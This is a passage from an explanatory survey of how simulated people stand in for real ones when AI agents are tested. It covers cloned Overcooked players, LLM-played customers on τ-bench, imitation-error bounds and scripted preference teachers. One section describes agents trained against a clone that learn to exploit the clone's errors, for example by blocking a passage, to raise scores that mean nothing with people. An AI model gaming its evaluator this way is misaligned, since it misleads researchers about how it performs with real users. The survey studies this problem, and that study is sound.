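The clone predicted single moves best but built too slowly, probably because its small errors accumulated. Adding search made the predictions slightly worse but brought the building speed close to that of real people. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all the other models. The assistants trained with the search-based models did best overall, so the researchers chose the last model in the table for their main tests.

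The choice of human proxy changes how useful an assistant appears. With a clone that finished 71 percent of the house alone, an assistant raised the finished share by 9 percentage points. With the search-based model, which finished 90 percent alone, a newly trained assistant raised it by less than 3 points. A slow proxy leaves more work undone, so it exaggerates the assistant's contribution to the finished house.

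The researchers then compared three assistants, first with the search-based human model and then with people. The first assistant predicts the person's next action and takes it when its confidence is high, like code autocomplete. The second builds on the first and imitates the recorded human helper. The third, AssistanceZero, estimates the hidden blueprint and plans ahead. In simulation, the human model needed 245 actions alone, 240 with the first assistant, 241 with the second and 179 with AssistanceZero.

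Each real participant built the same house five times. The first build was practice, and the other four were done in random order: alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. People rated the imitating assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and the human expert at 4.0. AssistanceZero also significantly reduced the number of actions people needed compared with building alone. The two assistants ranked in the same order as in simulation, and the imitating assistant's low rating matched its tiny effect there.

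AssistanceZero was trained and later tested with the same human model, so its lead in simulation was partly suspect. The test with people removes much of that doubt. But people used only the assistant trained with the chosen model, so the study can't show whether the best human model in simulation produces the best assistant for people, or whether training with the plain clone would have worked as well for them.

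### Customers played by language models

Tests of conversational assistants usually replace the customer with a language model that has written instructions, for example to return an air purifier and ask for a refund to PayPal. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared these simulators with 451 real people. The study used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent with access to a company's database handles requests about flights and shop orders. A program gives a reward of 1 if the database ends in the expected state and 0 otherwise.

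People recruited online in the United States played the customers in 165 tasks, and three separate groups covered every task. Thirty-one language models played the same customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 in every case, so differences in the results come from the customer. After each conversation, people answered a survey on whether the task had succeeded and how the conversation had felt.

The researchers summarize each simulator's likeness to people in a score from 0 to 100, the User-Sim Index:

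USI = (*D1* + *D2* + *D3* + *D4* + 100 · (1 − *ECE*) + *Eval*) / 6

The four *D* scores compare how simulated and real customers write: their style, how much information they give at once, how they ask for or express doubt about something, and how they react when things go wrong. Each *D* averages several measures, such as the share of messages with polite words. For a measure with value *M* for the simulator and *H* for people, the score is

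200 · min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*).

GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0 percent of its messages and people in 15.3 percent, which gives a score of 200 × 15.3 / 64.3, or about 48. Very short messages made up 1.0 percent of GPT-4o's messages and 29.0 percent of people's, which gives a score of about 7.

*ECE*, the expected calibration error, measures how far the agent's success rate with the simulator differs from its rate with people. The researchers calculate this difference at each of five levels of task difficulty and average the results, weighted by the number of tasks at each level. *Eval* measures how closely the simulator's survey answers match people's.

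| Customer | Index | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 92.7 | 0.081 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.0 | 0.119 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.7 | 0.111 |
| GPT-4o | 71.2 | 0.096 |
| CoSER-8B (specialized) | 67.2 | 0.109 |
| UserLM-8B (specialized) | 62.0 | 0.140 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.7 | 0.101 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.3 | 0.081 |
| HumanLM-opinion (specialized) | 46.9 | 0.192 |

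No simulator resembled people nearly as closely as people resemble one another. Newer and more capable models were not reliably better, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The index is a poor guide to choosing a test partner, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored among the lowest, yet it reproduced the agent's success rates as well as one group of people reproduced another's. Across all 31 simulators, the rank correlation between a high index and a low calibration error is only about 0.23, even though calibration error is one of the index's six parts. A simulator can write differently from a person and still produce the right success rate, perhaps because several differences cancel out. Zhou and colleagues advise reporting the parts separately.

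### Easier customers, kinder ratings

The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8 percent. The researchers call this an "easy mode" and attribute it to the simulators giving complete information early and cooperating when the agent makes mistakes. In one task, a person returning an air purifier gave only a name and ZIP code, then an account name when that failed, and could not identify the order. The person sent eight messages, while GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full, polite sentences and finished in three messages.

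The simulators also generally rated the agent more favorably than people did. On a three-option question about how human the agent seemed, GPT-5.1's ratings averaged 1.11 points higher than people's, more than half the length of the scale. Its ratings of willingness to use the agent again were 0.83 points higher on a five-option scale. The paper's summary describes simulated feedback as uniformly more positive, but GPT-5.1 rated task completion slightly lower than people did.

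The automatic reward also agreed poorly with people's judgments. People judged the task a success in 70.6 percent of the conversations with a reward of 0, and a failure or only a partial success in 33 percent of those with a reward of 1. They rated both groups of conversations nearly the same on efficiency, human-likeness and overall quality.

This shows that the reward doesn't measure customer satisfaction, but not that the reward is wrong. Customers can't see the database, so if the agent refunds the wrong item and politely confirms the refund, the customer may leave satisfied even though the database check catches the error. In other cases the check itself is wrong, because it accepts only one outcome or the task is flawed, and later audits found such flaws in this version of τ-bench. A benchmark needs to measure both whether the agent did the task correctly and whether the customer was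 satisfied, and the simulated customer is a poor source for measuring satisfaction.

The human baseline also has limits. The participants were acting, and a person who really needs a refund may be more persistent. The researchers kept only conversations that a language model had approved for effort and good role-playing. In a check on 51 conversations, this filter rejected 6 of the 40 that one researcher considered acceptable. Some of the least cooperative people are therefore missing, as in the Overcooked and Hanabi recordings, and the real gap may be wider.

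The study also can't show whether simulated customers rank agents in the wrong order, because people talked to only one agent. If every agent gained 14 points from an easy customer, the order would not change. But an agent that handles vague or impatient customers well gets no benefit from that skill when customers are clear and patient, so simulators may hide the differences that matter most. The researchers repeated the simulated tests with a second agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that five simulators ranked in largely the same order by how closely they resembled people, but this doesn't show whether the simulators rank agents correctly.

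### Prompted and trained simulators

Twenty-seven of the 31 simulators are general-purpose models instructed to act as a customer. They were not fitted to recorded customer behavior, so they are not clones of customers. Most such models are trained to be helpful assistants, and the habits of a good assistant, such as giving complete and courteous answers, make a simulated customer unrealistic.

Better instructions may not fix this. Zhou and colleagues rewrote the prompt for GPT-5-mini to correct its faults, asking it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 percent, closer to people's 11 percent. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 percent, further from people's 6 percent, and the calibration error grew from 0.18 to 0.29. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The researchers note that one prompt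 on 50 tasks is a small trial.

The alternative is to train a model on the user's side of conversations, which is behavior cloning with messages as the actions. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained such user language models and reported that they resemble people more closely than prompted assistants do. They also found that better assistants make worse user simulators. GPT-4o's score in coding and math conversations fell from 74.6 to 57.4 percent when their models played the user.

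They attribute the fall to more realistic users, who phrase requests in their own way and reveal what they want bit by bit. The τ-bench results allow another explanation, that an assistant can fail because the simulator never states the problem properly. The agent there succeeded less often with all four specialized simulators tested, including UserLM-8B, the model from this work, than with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' difficulty in following complicated role-playing instructions. UserLM-8B sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

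A lower score is therefore not necessarily more accurate. Part of GPT-4o's 17-point fall may come from realistic vagueness and part from a weak simulator, and separating the two would require having people do the same coding and math tasks. The τ-bench result isn't a fair test of training either, because the specialized models are small and none learned from customer service conversations like the ones in the test. The researchers kept their 451 participants' conversations out of training so they could be used for testing. The obvious next experiment is to train on a separate set of such conversations.

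### How the three settings compare

The simulated people in all three settings usually got the direction of an effect right when the effect was large. In the exceptions, a helpful copilot lowered the success rate of the cloned drone pilots and appeared harmful when tested with simulated expert pilots on the robot arm. In both cases, the simulated pilots' skill was far from that of the people the copilot was meant for. Estimates of effect size were much less reliable, with errors in the landing rate of more than 35 percentage points for Yoneda and colleagues' scripted pilots and nearly 90 for Schaff and Walter's clones.

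The two kinds of proxy bias scores in opposite directions. Clones of pilots and builders are trained on a few minutes or hours of recordings and are usually clumsier than people, so the pair's score comes out too low. Prompted language models, trained on vast amounts of text, are too competent and patient as simulated customers, so the score comes out too high. No fixed correction would work for both, because lowering scores to correct for prompted customers would make the clones' scores even less accurate.

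Conversation also differs in what counts as success. In customer service, the customer's opinion is part of the result, so a simulator may have to supply that opinion as well as the customer's behavior. Whether a spacecraft landed safely or a block matches the blueprint can be determined without asking the person. A later section covers simulated judges in the training of language models.

Almost no studies in these areas have tested whether proxies and people rank many agents in the same order, which the Overcooked studies could measure for five agents. One exception, described in Zhou and colleagues' survey of earlier work, compared 18 assistants on math and writing tasks using 909 conversations. Simulators with a profile of the user agreed better with human evaluations than simulators without one, but the profiles did not help reliably in every respect. Math and writing help also differs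 greatly from physical control tasks such as landing a drone.

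## Why cloned people behave unlike people

The cloned people in the earlier sections crashed cars, missed landings and sometimes produced the wrong ranking of agents. These faults have several causes, and fixing one often does not fix the others.

### Small errors accumulate

A clone's mistakes change the situations it faces next. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that the worst-case performance loss from these mistakes grows with the square of the task's length.

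Suppose a person and a clone each play *T* moves with the same agent. In any situation, the total variation distance between them is half the sum of the absolute differences in the probabilities they give each action. If the person goes left 70 percent of the time and the clone 69 percent, and both otherwise go right, the distance is 0.01. Let *ε* be the average distance over the situations the person reaches with this agent.

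Now imagine a game in which the person makes the first *k* moves and the clone makes the rest. Raising *k* by one changes who makes a single move, in a situation that the person's own play produced. This can shift the distribution of whole games by at most *ε_k*, the average distance at that move. Going from a game played entirely by the clone to one played entirely by the person takes *T* such swaps, so

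distance between the two distributions of games ≤ *ε₁* + *ε₂* + … + *ε_T* = *Tε*.

The distance between distributions runs from 0 (the games are statistically identical) to 1 (they have nothing in common). An Overcooked test game lasts 400 timesteps, so with *ε* = 0.01 the bound is 4. This rules out nothing, because the distance can't exceed 1.

The same quantity limits the error in the score. If possible scores span a range *R*, the clone's average score can differ from the person's by at most *R* · *Tε*. When each move can lose up to one point, *R* is *T* and the limit becomes *T*²*ε*, which is how researchers usually quote Ross and Bagnell's result.

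When two agents are ranked, the bound allows the better agent's score to be too low by *R* · *Tε* and the worse agent's to be too high by the same amount. If their true scores differ by 10 percent of the range, the order is certain only if 2*Tε* < 0.1, which for 400 moves requires *ε* below 0.000125. No realistic set of recordings could establish that *ε* is this small. Estimating a single 50:50 choice with a standard error of 0.000125 would take about 16 million visits to the same situation.

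Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, explain the quadratic growth by supposing that a clone never recovers from its first mistake. The clone makes that mistake at move *t* with probability *ε*(1 − *ε*)^(*t*−1), and then loses everything from that move to the end. The last column of the table applies this to a 400-move game.

| Error per move, *ε* | Bound on the distance between games, *Tε* | Average share of the game lost without recovery |
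|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4 (no information) | 76% |
| 0.001 | 0.4 | 18% |
| 0.000125 | 0.05 | 2.5% |

Real gaps are often much smaller, because most mistakes are not fatal. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a limit of *uTε* on the extra reward lost, where *u* is the most that one wrong move can lose if the imitated person plays on from there. Suppose an Overcooked pair earns 200 points in 400 timesteps, or half a point per timestep, and a wrong step wastes two timesteps. Then *u* is one point, and the four mistakes expected at *ε* = 0.01 lose about four of the 200 points. In Hanabi, a wrong play that takes the last life loses the whole score, so *u* is as large as it can be. This probably explains why plain clones can do passably in an open kitchen but ruin so many Hanabi games.

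Many differences between cloned and real people don't affect the score, such as which of two equally close onions a player picks up. Others lower every agent's score by a similar amount, so the ranking stays the same. The bound covers the worst case, in which every error hurts one agent and helps the other.

However, the smaller limit counts the clone's errors in the situations the clone itself reaches, while held-out recordings contain only situations that people reached with other people. The difference can be large, as in an example Ross and colleagues cite from sequence prediction, where a model predicts each item from the one before. A model that errs once in a hundred items when given the correct previous item would make four mistakes in 400 items. By their formula, it can make about 175 when it works from its own previous output.

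### Asking people again

The standard remedy is data aggregation, or DAgger, which Ross and colleagues introduced. They train a clone on recordings and let it play. They then ask the person it imitates (the "expert") for the right action in each situation the clone reached, add the answers to the data and train again. After enough rounds, the data include the situations that the clone's own mistakes lead to. They tested this on steering in a racing game, with a human expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planner as the expert.

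DAgger helps where recovery is possible, but Rajaraman and colleagues proved that it can't help in the worst case. For any learning method, even one that can question the expert, there is a problem where the expected loss is at least about |*S*|*T*²/*N*, where |*S*| is the number of possible situations and *N* the number of games recorded. Plain behavior cloning already achieves this rate when the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and nearly achieves it when the expert's choices vary. Knowing the exact rules by which moves change the situation lowers the upper bound on the loss to about |*S*|*T*^1.5/*N* for a consistent expert. Researchers who test agents in a simulator usually know the rules, so this result may be useful for building proxies.

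The guarantee for varied choices holds on average over all the data sets the researchers might have collected. A proxy test typically uses one clone fitted to one data set, so the clone's accidental preferences don't cancel out. They would partly cancel if the test used several clones fitted to different recordings.

DAgger is also hard to use for human proxies because people must say what they would do in games they aren't playing, and their answers may differ from what they do under time pressure. Carroll and colleagues suggest avoiding this by having people regularly play with the current agent and retraining the human model on those games. But this requires much of the time from human players that a proxy is supposed to save.

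Another way to limit the damage is to reduce the number of decisions. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the common practice of having a robot's policy choose a run of actions at once, which researchers often justify as a way to reduce compounding errors. A clone that chose eight moves at a time would make 50 decisions in a 400-move game. The drawback for a test partner is that it can't react to the agent in the middle of a run.

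### Agents learn to use the errors

So far the agent under test has been a bystander. If it trained with a clone, it had a reason to seek out the clone's errors, because reinforcement learning keeps whatever raises the score. Write the score with a clone as

*J*(agent, clone) = *J*(agent, person) + *e*(agent),

where *e* is the clone's error for that agent. Training to raise the left side can raise either term on the right. Raising *e* is often the easier way, and it has no value with people.

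A hand-written rule in the 2019 Overcooked clones is a possible example. It makes a clone move at random after three timesteps in one place. An agent trained with such a clone could learn to block a narrow passage until the clone moves away, but a person might wait for the agent to move. The training and test clones both have the rule, so the trick would also work in the test.

The same problem affects researchers who only choose among finished agents. Suppose 100 agents are equally good with people, and the proxy's error varies between agents with a standard deviation of 10 points. The agent with the highest proxy score will appear about 25 points better than it is, even though no agent trained with the proxy. This effect grows with the number of agents researchers try.

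The usual safeguards are separating the data, separating the people and hiding the test model. Training with one clone and testing with another, each fitted to separate data, keeps an agent from learning the quirks of one fit. It doesn't fix faults the clones share, such as the rule for getting unstuck or a feature that the network never receives. In the 2019 study, the two clones differed enough that a planner using one to predict the other got stuck in loops, but they were still similar enough to favor agents trained with human data.

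Researchers can also exclude from the test clone's data anyone whose games trained the agent. This keeps one player's habits from appearing in both halves of the data, but each clone then learns from fewer people, and both groups still come from the same website or university. Knott and colleagues had 28 to 31 games for each of their new kitchens. They considered cloning every player separately but could not collect enough games from each person, so the clones in their population differed only in the random starting point of training.

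Hiding the test model, as the Hanabi organizers do by keeping their proxies on their own server, prevents agents from training with it directly but doesn't make it more like a person. Entrants can still build a similar clone from public recordings, and they can learn from each published score which designs do well with the hidden model. Limiting the number of attempts, as the Hanabi organizers also do, reduces how much entrants can learn from the scores.

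Testing with a different kind of human model is a stricter check, because a planner with human-like flaws probably shares fewer faults with a neural network fitted to recordings. Knott and colleagues used a different kind of model for half of their simulated partners, but this gave an advantage to the agents that had trained with both kinds.

### Different people blend into one

A clone without memory, trained on both clockwise and counterclockwise players, picks a direction afresh at each fork. If the recorded players split evenly, it picks each direction with probability ½. Over four forks, it therefore keeps one direction in only one game in eight, whereas every recorded player kept one in every game.

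The clone's 50:50 prediction is the best possible given only the current situation, with a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, at each fork. A model that remembered the player's first choice would also lose 0.69 at the first fork but nothing afterward, for an average of 0.17. Researchers can therefore detect the problem from held-out loss only if they also fit a model with memory, because otherwise consistent players with different habits look the same as players who choose at random.

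The blend can hide the skill the test should measure. For example, one agent might always go clockwise, while another guesses at the first fork and then copies its partner's last direction. Either agent collides when its partner goes the other way.

| Agent | Average collisions with people, over four forks | Average collisions with the memoryless clone |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes clockwise | 2 | 2 |
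| Copies the partner's last direction | 0.5 | 2 |

The second agent has a quarter as many collisions as the first when playing with people, but the same number when playing with the clone. The clone is also misleading about the first agent, even though the average number of collisions is the same as with people. Half of the first agent's games with people would have no collisions and half would have four, while most of its games with the clone would have one, two or three. If a fourth collision makes people give up, the average is of very little use to a researcher.

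A hidden style variable, like the *z* that GAMMA learns from recordings, keeps different people's habits separate if the tester draws a new value for each game.

### A prior over whole policies

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, derive a style variable without recording anyone doing the task. They start from Boltzmann rationality, a standard model of people in which the probability of a course of action is proportional to exp(*β* · reward). People therefore usually, but not always, choose the course with the highest reward, and *β* controls how reliably they do so. In this model, a person's past moves don't help predict the next one once the current situation is known.

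Their example is a commuter who can take three routes to work. Route B is the best, but the commuter takes route A four days in a row. Boltzmann rationality still predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats each day's choice as a separate slip. Laidlaw and Dragan apply the same formula to entire policies:

*p*(*π*) ∝ exp(*β* · *J*(*π*)),

where *J*(*π*) is the expected total reward of a person who follows policy *π*. Each observed move then changes the probabilities of the policies by Bayes' rule, and after four days the model predicts route A.

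Suppose that in the kitchen with two directions, each kind of player goes in their usual direction 95 percent of the time. After one clockwise choice, the probability that the player is a clockwise player is 0.95. The probability that they go clockwise at the next fork is then 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.905, compared with 0.5 for the memoryless clone.

To make the calculation possible, the researchers train a neural network that takes the situation and a random *z* and outputs action probabilities. The training rewards policies for scoring well and for differing from one another. A second network enforces this variety by learning to tell the generated policies from policies drawn at random. The researchers also set the distribution to favor policies that nearly always take the same action in a given situation, because the past moves of such players are the most informative.

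They first tested the model on simulated walkers who went back and forth around an obstacle. The walkers ranged from those who picked a side at random to those who always took their usual side. The new model predicted all of them better than Boltzmann rationality did, and it predicted the most consistent ones best. They then tested it on the human games from the 2019 study, in three of the kitchens. Boltzmann rationality and a self-play agent predicted people's moves no better than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as a behavior clone, though it had no data from human games in advance and could only adjust to each player during a game of less than three minutes.

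This is strong evidence that consistent habits explain much of what looks like human error. But the method requires a known reward and people who play reasonably well, so it suits Overcooked better than a task where people's goals are unclear.

The researchers also used the model to train agents, which they tested with a behavior-cloned proxy. These agents scored consistently higher than agents trained with Boltzmann rationality and nearly as high as an agent trained with a clone. Agents that remembered their partner's earlier moves did about as well as agents without memory. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that agents with memory may simply be harder to train. Another possible explanation follows from the two-direction example. If the test clone had no memory, like the clone in the 2019 study, it had few lasting habits to learn, so an agent could gain little by remembering its earlier moves.

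They defend using the clone by writing that scores with it correlated well with real play in 2019. This is generous, because people in that study played with only three types of agent.

### People change and clones stay the same

A style variable gives each simulated player fixed habits for a whole game, but real players adapt their habits to their partner. In the 2019 study's Coordination Ring layout, Carroll and colleagues saw self-play agents keep colliding with people until the person gave way. A clone with fixed habits would keep colliding for the whole game unless it got past by luck.

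How much this matters is harder to establish, because Carroll and colleagues did not measure how people's play changed during a game. They measured how well their clones predicted people's moves in games with agents, and the clones did far better than the self-play agents, which predict that everyone plays like them. But they averaged the result over whole games, so we can't tell from it whether people drifted away from the clones as they learned. Splitting the same measurement into early and late moves would be a simple test. If people adapt, the clone's loss should rise over a game with an unusual agent and stay flat with a more natural one.

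Learning may also explain part of the gap between people and cloned pilots when both used Schaff and Walter's copilot, though the clones lacked skill too.

A proxy that doesn't adapt to an agent as people do can rank agents in the wrong order, even if it is otherwise accurate. Suppose agent A has odd habits, and people score 100 points with it in their first game but 180 once they have learned those habits. With agent B, they score 150 from the start. A perfect clone of a first-time player ranks B above A. That ranking is right for a museum exhibit that each visitor plays once, but wrong for a robot that works with the same person every day, so a proxy can be judged only against people with a stated amount of practice.

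Carroll and colleagues propose the natural remedy, a model with memory. Like the recurrent Hanabi clones, it can react to what its partner has done. However, it is trained on recordings of people playing with other people, which lack examples of a person learning to adapt to an agent that doesn't behave like one. After a collision in such a game, one of the two players usually moves aside, so the model may learn that waiting works. Paired with an agent that never moves aside, it could keep waiting, whereas a person would choose another route after the third collision and remember it.

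Laidlaw and Dragan's model doesn't fill this gap either. It uses a player's past moves to infer which fixed policy the player is following. Its predictions therefore change as it sees more moves, but it doesn't represent players who adapt their own behavior.

Recording people as they play with a wide range of agents, including bad ones, should improve clones more than using a larger network. The recordings would show how long people take to notice an agent's habit and how they respond. But a new agent might have habits that none of the recorded agents had. To test whether a clone can handle this, researchers could leave one type of agent out of its training data and check whether it predicts how people learn to play with that type.

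### Too few games

Most of these faults get worse when data are scarce. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, isolated this problem by replacing the real person with an artificial one whose policy they knew. This artificial person plans the next job in the kitchen and takes the first step of the plan, but at every timestep it has a 50 percent chance of doing nothing. They chose this rate to match the recordings, in which roughly 40 to 65 percent of people's actions were waits, probably because the game runs too fast for people to act usefully at every step.

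Two copies of the artificial human played one game in each of 40 randomly generated kitchens, which gave about 32,000 moves, more than the 2019 study had for a single clone. But the clones had to work in kitchens they hadn't seen, and their input was the full game state of 910 numbers instead of a few dozen hand-picked features.

When paired with copies of themselves, the plain clones did the first few jobs and then got stuck, so they never delivered a soup in any of the five test kitchens. Yet their average loss on held-out moves was 1.60, about the same as the 1.61 and 1.70 of two improved clones that did deliver soups. The plain clones kept their loss low by giving too much probability to waiting.

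Such a loss means little. The artificial human waits about half the time, so a rule that ignores the kitchen and always gives "wait" a probability of 0.5 and each of the other five actions 0.1 would have a loss of about 1.50. That rule would predict better than all three clones but would be a useless partner.

The researchers then trained agents with the clones and tested those agents with the artificial human. Agents trained with plain clones did worse than self-play agents, which trained without a human model. The 2019 clones had hand-picked features and data from the same kitchens they played in, which may explain why the 2019 result seems to contradict this one.

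### Starting from good play

Training moves a neural network's weights away from their starting values only as far as the data require, so when the data set is small, the starting weights act like a prior belief. Random weights amount to a belief that people act at random. In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang and colleagues instead started from the weights of a self-play agent trained in about 1.5 million generated kitchens, then fitted them to the human moves. In the second improved version, they fitted only the last layer.

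Agents trained with these improved clones earned the highest scores with the artificial human in almost all the test kitchens, though sometimes by small margins. They also stayed out of its way, whereas the self-play agents often forced it to change course.

The repair probably looked easier with this artificial human than it would be with people. Apart from its pauses, it moves like a competent planner, so good play is an almost ideal starting point for a model of it. The researchers reply that its scores are far below optimal, as people's are, and that two other artificial humans gave similar results in preliminary experiments. They agree that the method needs testing with real people.

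The two other versions are another example of how measures of likeness can conflict. Yang and colleagues tuned all three versions to the same human recordings. The version whose scores came closest to people's predicted their moves less well than the main version, with a loss of 3.19 compared with 1.62.

Good play is also a doubtful starting point when there are several good ways to play. In Hanabi, a strong self-play agent uses a private code, and a clone that started from that agent would have to unlearn the code with only a small number of human games to learn from. The Hanabi proxies instead started from human play and improved it under a penalty.

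A clone that starts from self-play weights has another disadvantage as a test partner. Where the data are thin, it will behave like the self-play agent, so it probably favors self-play agents for the same reason that the 2019 test clone favored agents trained with human data. Yang and colleagues avoided this by using their improved clones only to train agents and keeping the artificial human for the test.

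### Tests written by hand

Another way to deal with limited data is to program human-like behavior into the model. Knott and colleagues built a partner that lists the jobs to be done, picks one and plans a path. Its settings control how many jobs it looks ahead, whether it considers its partner's plans and how often it pauses or makes mistakes. Because it plans, it behaves sensibly in situations that no recording covers. Agents trained with one such partner handled unusual situations better than agents trained with one clone, but both groups scored nearly the same on average with the panel of simulated partners.

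The hand-written tests described earlier are meant to detect such differences. The researchers listed situations that might cause trouble, much as programmers do when testing software. They turned each situation into a starting position, then added more after watching trained agents and trying to confuse them. They varied details such as where objects lay, ran 50 trials and recorded the share that the agent passed. To check the tests themselves, they ran their hand-built partner through them with its abilities set to maximum.

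| What the test varies | Example | What the agent should do | Hand-built partner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The situation | A finished soup is sitting on a counter | Pick it up and deliver it | 86% |
| The partner's behavior | The partner, carrying a soup, walks straight at the agent | Move out of the way | 95% |
| The partner's behavior over time | The partner stands still or acts at random | Take over its work | 75% |

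The learned agents scored lower in all three groups, so the tests were possible to pass. A high score is weaker evidence, because the tests cover only the problems that somebody thought of.

Such tests avoid several of the faults in this section. A scripted partner that stands still does so in every trial, without accumulating errors or blending habits. Researchers could also use the same method to test a proxy, for instance by giving people and their clone a partner that stops working and comparing how long each takes to notice.

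But Knott and colleagues had to discard situations in which the right move was ambiguous. If the partner is empty-handed and the team needs both an onion and a dish, for example, fetching either can be right, depending on what the partner prefers to do. Scoring against a fixed answer would penalize an agent for a reasonable choice. An agent needs to know something about its partner in these situations, so testing agents in them still requires people or a good model of people.

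## Scripted and learned teachers in tests of reward learning

In a typical test with a scripted teacher, a simulated robot has to learn to walk without access to the task's reward. The learner periodically sends two short clips of the robot's behavior to the teacher, which adds up the true reward in each clip and reports which total is higher. The learner fits its own reward function to these answers and trains the robot to maximize it. The researcher then measures how much of the true reward the robot earns.

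The teacher and the final score use the same reward, so the test measures only how well a method recovers that reward from answers computed from it.

### How B-Pref makes a teacher err

Earlier tests used a teacher that never made a mistake. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) considered this unrealistic, but testing every new method with people would have been too slow. Their benchmark, *B-Pref*, therefore uses a scripted teacher with adjustable faults.

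The teacher's answers come from a formula for a noisy choice between two clips, A and B:

*P*(A preferred) = exp(*β* · *R*_A) / [exp(*β* · *R*_A) + exp(*β* · *R*_B)], where *R* = Σ *γ*^(*H*−*t*) · *r_t*

Here *r_t* is the true reward at step *t* of a clip with *H* steps. This is the Boltzmann model from the previous section, applied to two options. At *β* = 0 the teacher picks at random, and as *β* grows without limit, the probability that it picks the clip with the higher *R* approaches 1. At *γ* = 1 every step counts equally. Lower values make the teacher short-sighted by giving the end of the clip the most weight, as a person who remembers the ending best might do.

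The benchmark adds three more faults. The teacher skips a question if neither clip earns enough reward to be worth comparing. It answers "equal" if the two totals are close. It also gives the opposite of its intended answer with a fixed probability *ε*, like a person who presses the wrong key.

Suppose a robot earns 0.1 points for each step it walks forward. In clip A it walks for 15 steps, then falls and lies still for five. In clip B it stands still for ten steps, then walks for ten. The true totals are 1.5 points for clip A and 1.0 for clip B.

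| Teacher | Setting | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | *β* unlimited | A, always |
| Noisy | *β* = 1 | A 62% of the time, B 38% |
| Mistaken | *ε* = 0.1 | A 90% of the time, B 10% |
| Skipping | skips if both totals are below 2 | no answer |
| Equal | "equal" if the totals differ by less than 0.6 | "equal" |
| Short-sighted | *γ* = 0.9 | B, always |

The short-sighted teacher picks B because the discounted totals are 0.47 for A and 0.65 for B.

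The noisy teacher's reliability depends on the units of the reward. If each step of walking earned 1 point instead of 0.1, the same teacher would pick A 99.3 percent of the time. Setting *β* = 1 can therefore produce a nearly perfect teacher in one task and a nearly random one in another.

The faults also differ in whether more answers can correct them. If the learner asks about these clips a thousand times, the mistaken teacher picks A about 900 times, so the majority answer is right. The short-sighted teacher picks B every time, so asking more questions only makes the learner more certain of the wrong answer.

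### What the benchmark found

Lee and colleagues tested two learners, PrefPPO and PEBBLE, on four simulated robot tasks: walking on two legs, walking on four legs, pressing a button, and sweeping a puck into a hole. Both learn a reward by fitting a neural network to the teacher's answers with cross-entropy loss, as in behavior cloning. PrefPPO trains the robot with the standard PPO algorithm. PEBBLE first lets the robot explore without any reward, so that early clips show varied behavior, and it updates the rewards of old experience whenever the learned reward changes.

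The score for walking is the learner's average true reward divided by that of an agent trained directly on the true reward. A learner that averages 600 points when the directly trained agent averages 800 scores 0.75. The score for each of the two arm tasks is the success rate.

PEBBLE did better than PrefPPO on most of the tasks, with large gains on the arm tasks. Both learners did fairly well with the perfect, skipping and equal teachers, but often badly with the mistaken and noisy ones. Both assume that answers follow the noisy formula with *β* = 1 and *γ* = 1, which is exactly how the noisy teacher answers. So a learner can have the right model of its teacher and still fail, probably because it gets too few answers to average out the noise.

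With the four-legged robot, the skipping and equal teachers were more useful than the perfect one. A perfect teacher picks one of two clips even when they are almost the same, which may train the learner to treat them as more different than they are.

The benchmark applies one fault at a time to isolate its effect. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that no single fault may match real behavior. They give general reasons for each fault, but no human data to support values such as the 10 percent error rate. Researchers still use these faults. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) combines all five in one teacher, and *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts them to yes-or-no answers about single clips. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that many methods have been shown to handle errors well only when every answer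 is equally likely to be wrong, and it proposes more complex error patterns.

### Scripted and human answers on the same tasks

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, collected human answers for 12 sets of recorded robot behavior and compared them with those of a perfect scripted teacher. For each set, people watched between 100 and 1,000 pairs of three-second clips. The researchers describe the rate of disagreement as "quite high" in all tasks but show the rates only in a chart.

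One example compares two clips of a four-legged robot in a maze. In one clip the robot is closer to the goal but has flipped over. The scripted teacher picks that clip because of the distance, while the person picks the other because a flipped robot is stuck. The script follows its reward correctly, but the reward leaves out something people care about. The teacher errors that B-Pref simulates would produce this disagreement only by chance.

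The researchers then used both sets of answers to train three kinds of reward model. The simplest scores each moment separately and adds up the results. The second has a memory of earlier moments. The third, their own, is a transformer that also learns which moments matter most. They trained robots on each learned reward and scored the robots on the task's original reward. The table shows the average scores over four data sets per task, and higher is better.

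| Task | Teacher | Step-by-step model | Model with memory | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Scripted | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| | Human | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopping and walking | Scripted | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
| | Human | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | Scripted | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |
| | Human | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The three models rank in the same order with both teachers in the maze and arm tasks. In hopping and walking, the model with memory ranks first with the scripted teacher, but the transformer ranks first with people, by almost 13 points.

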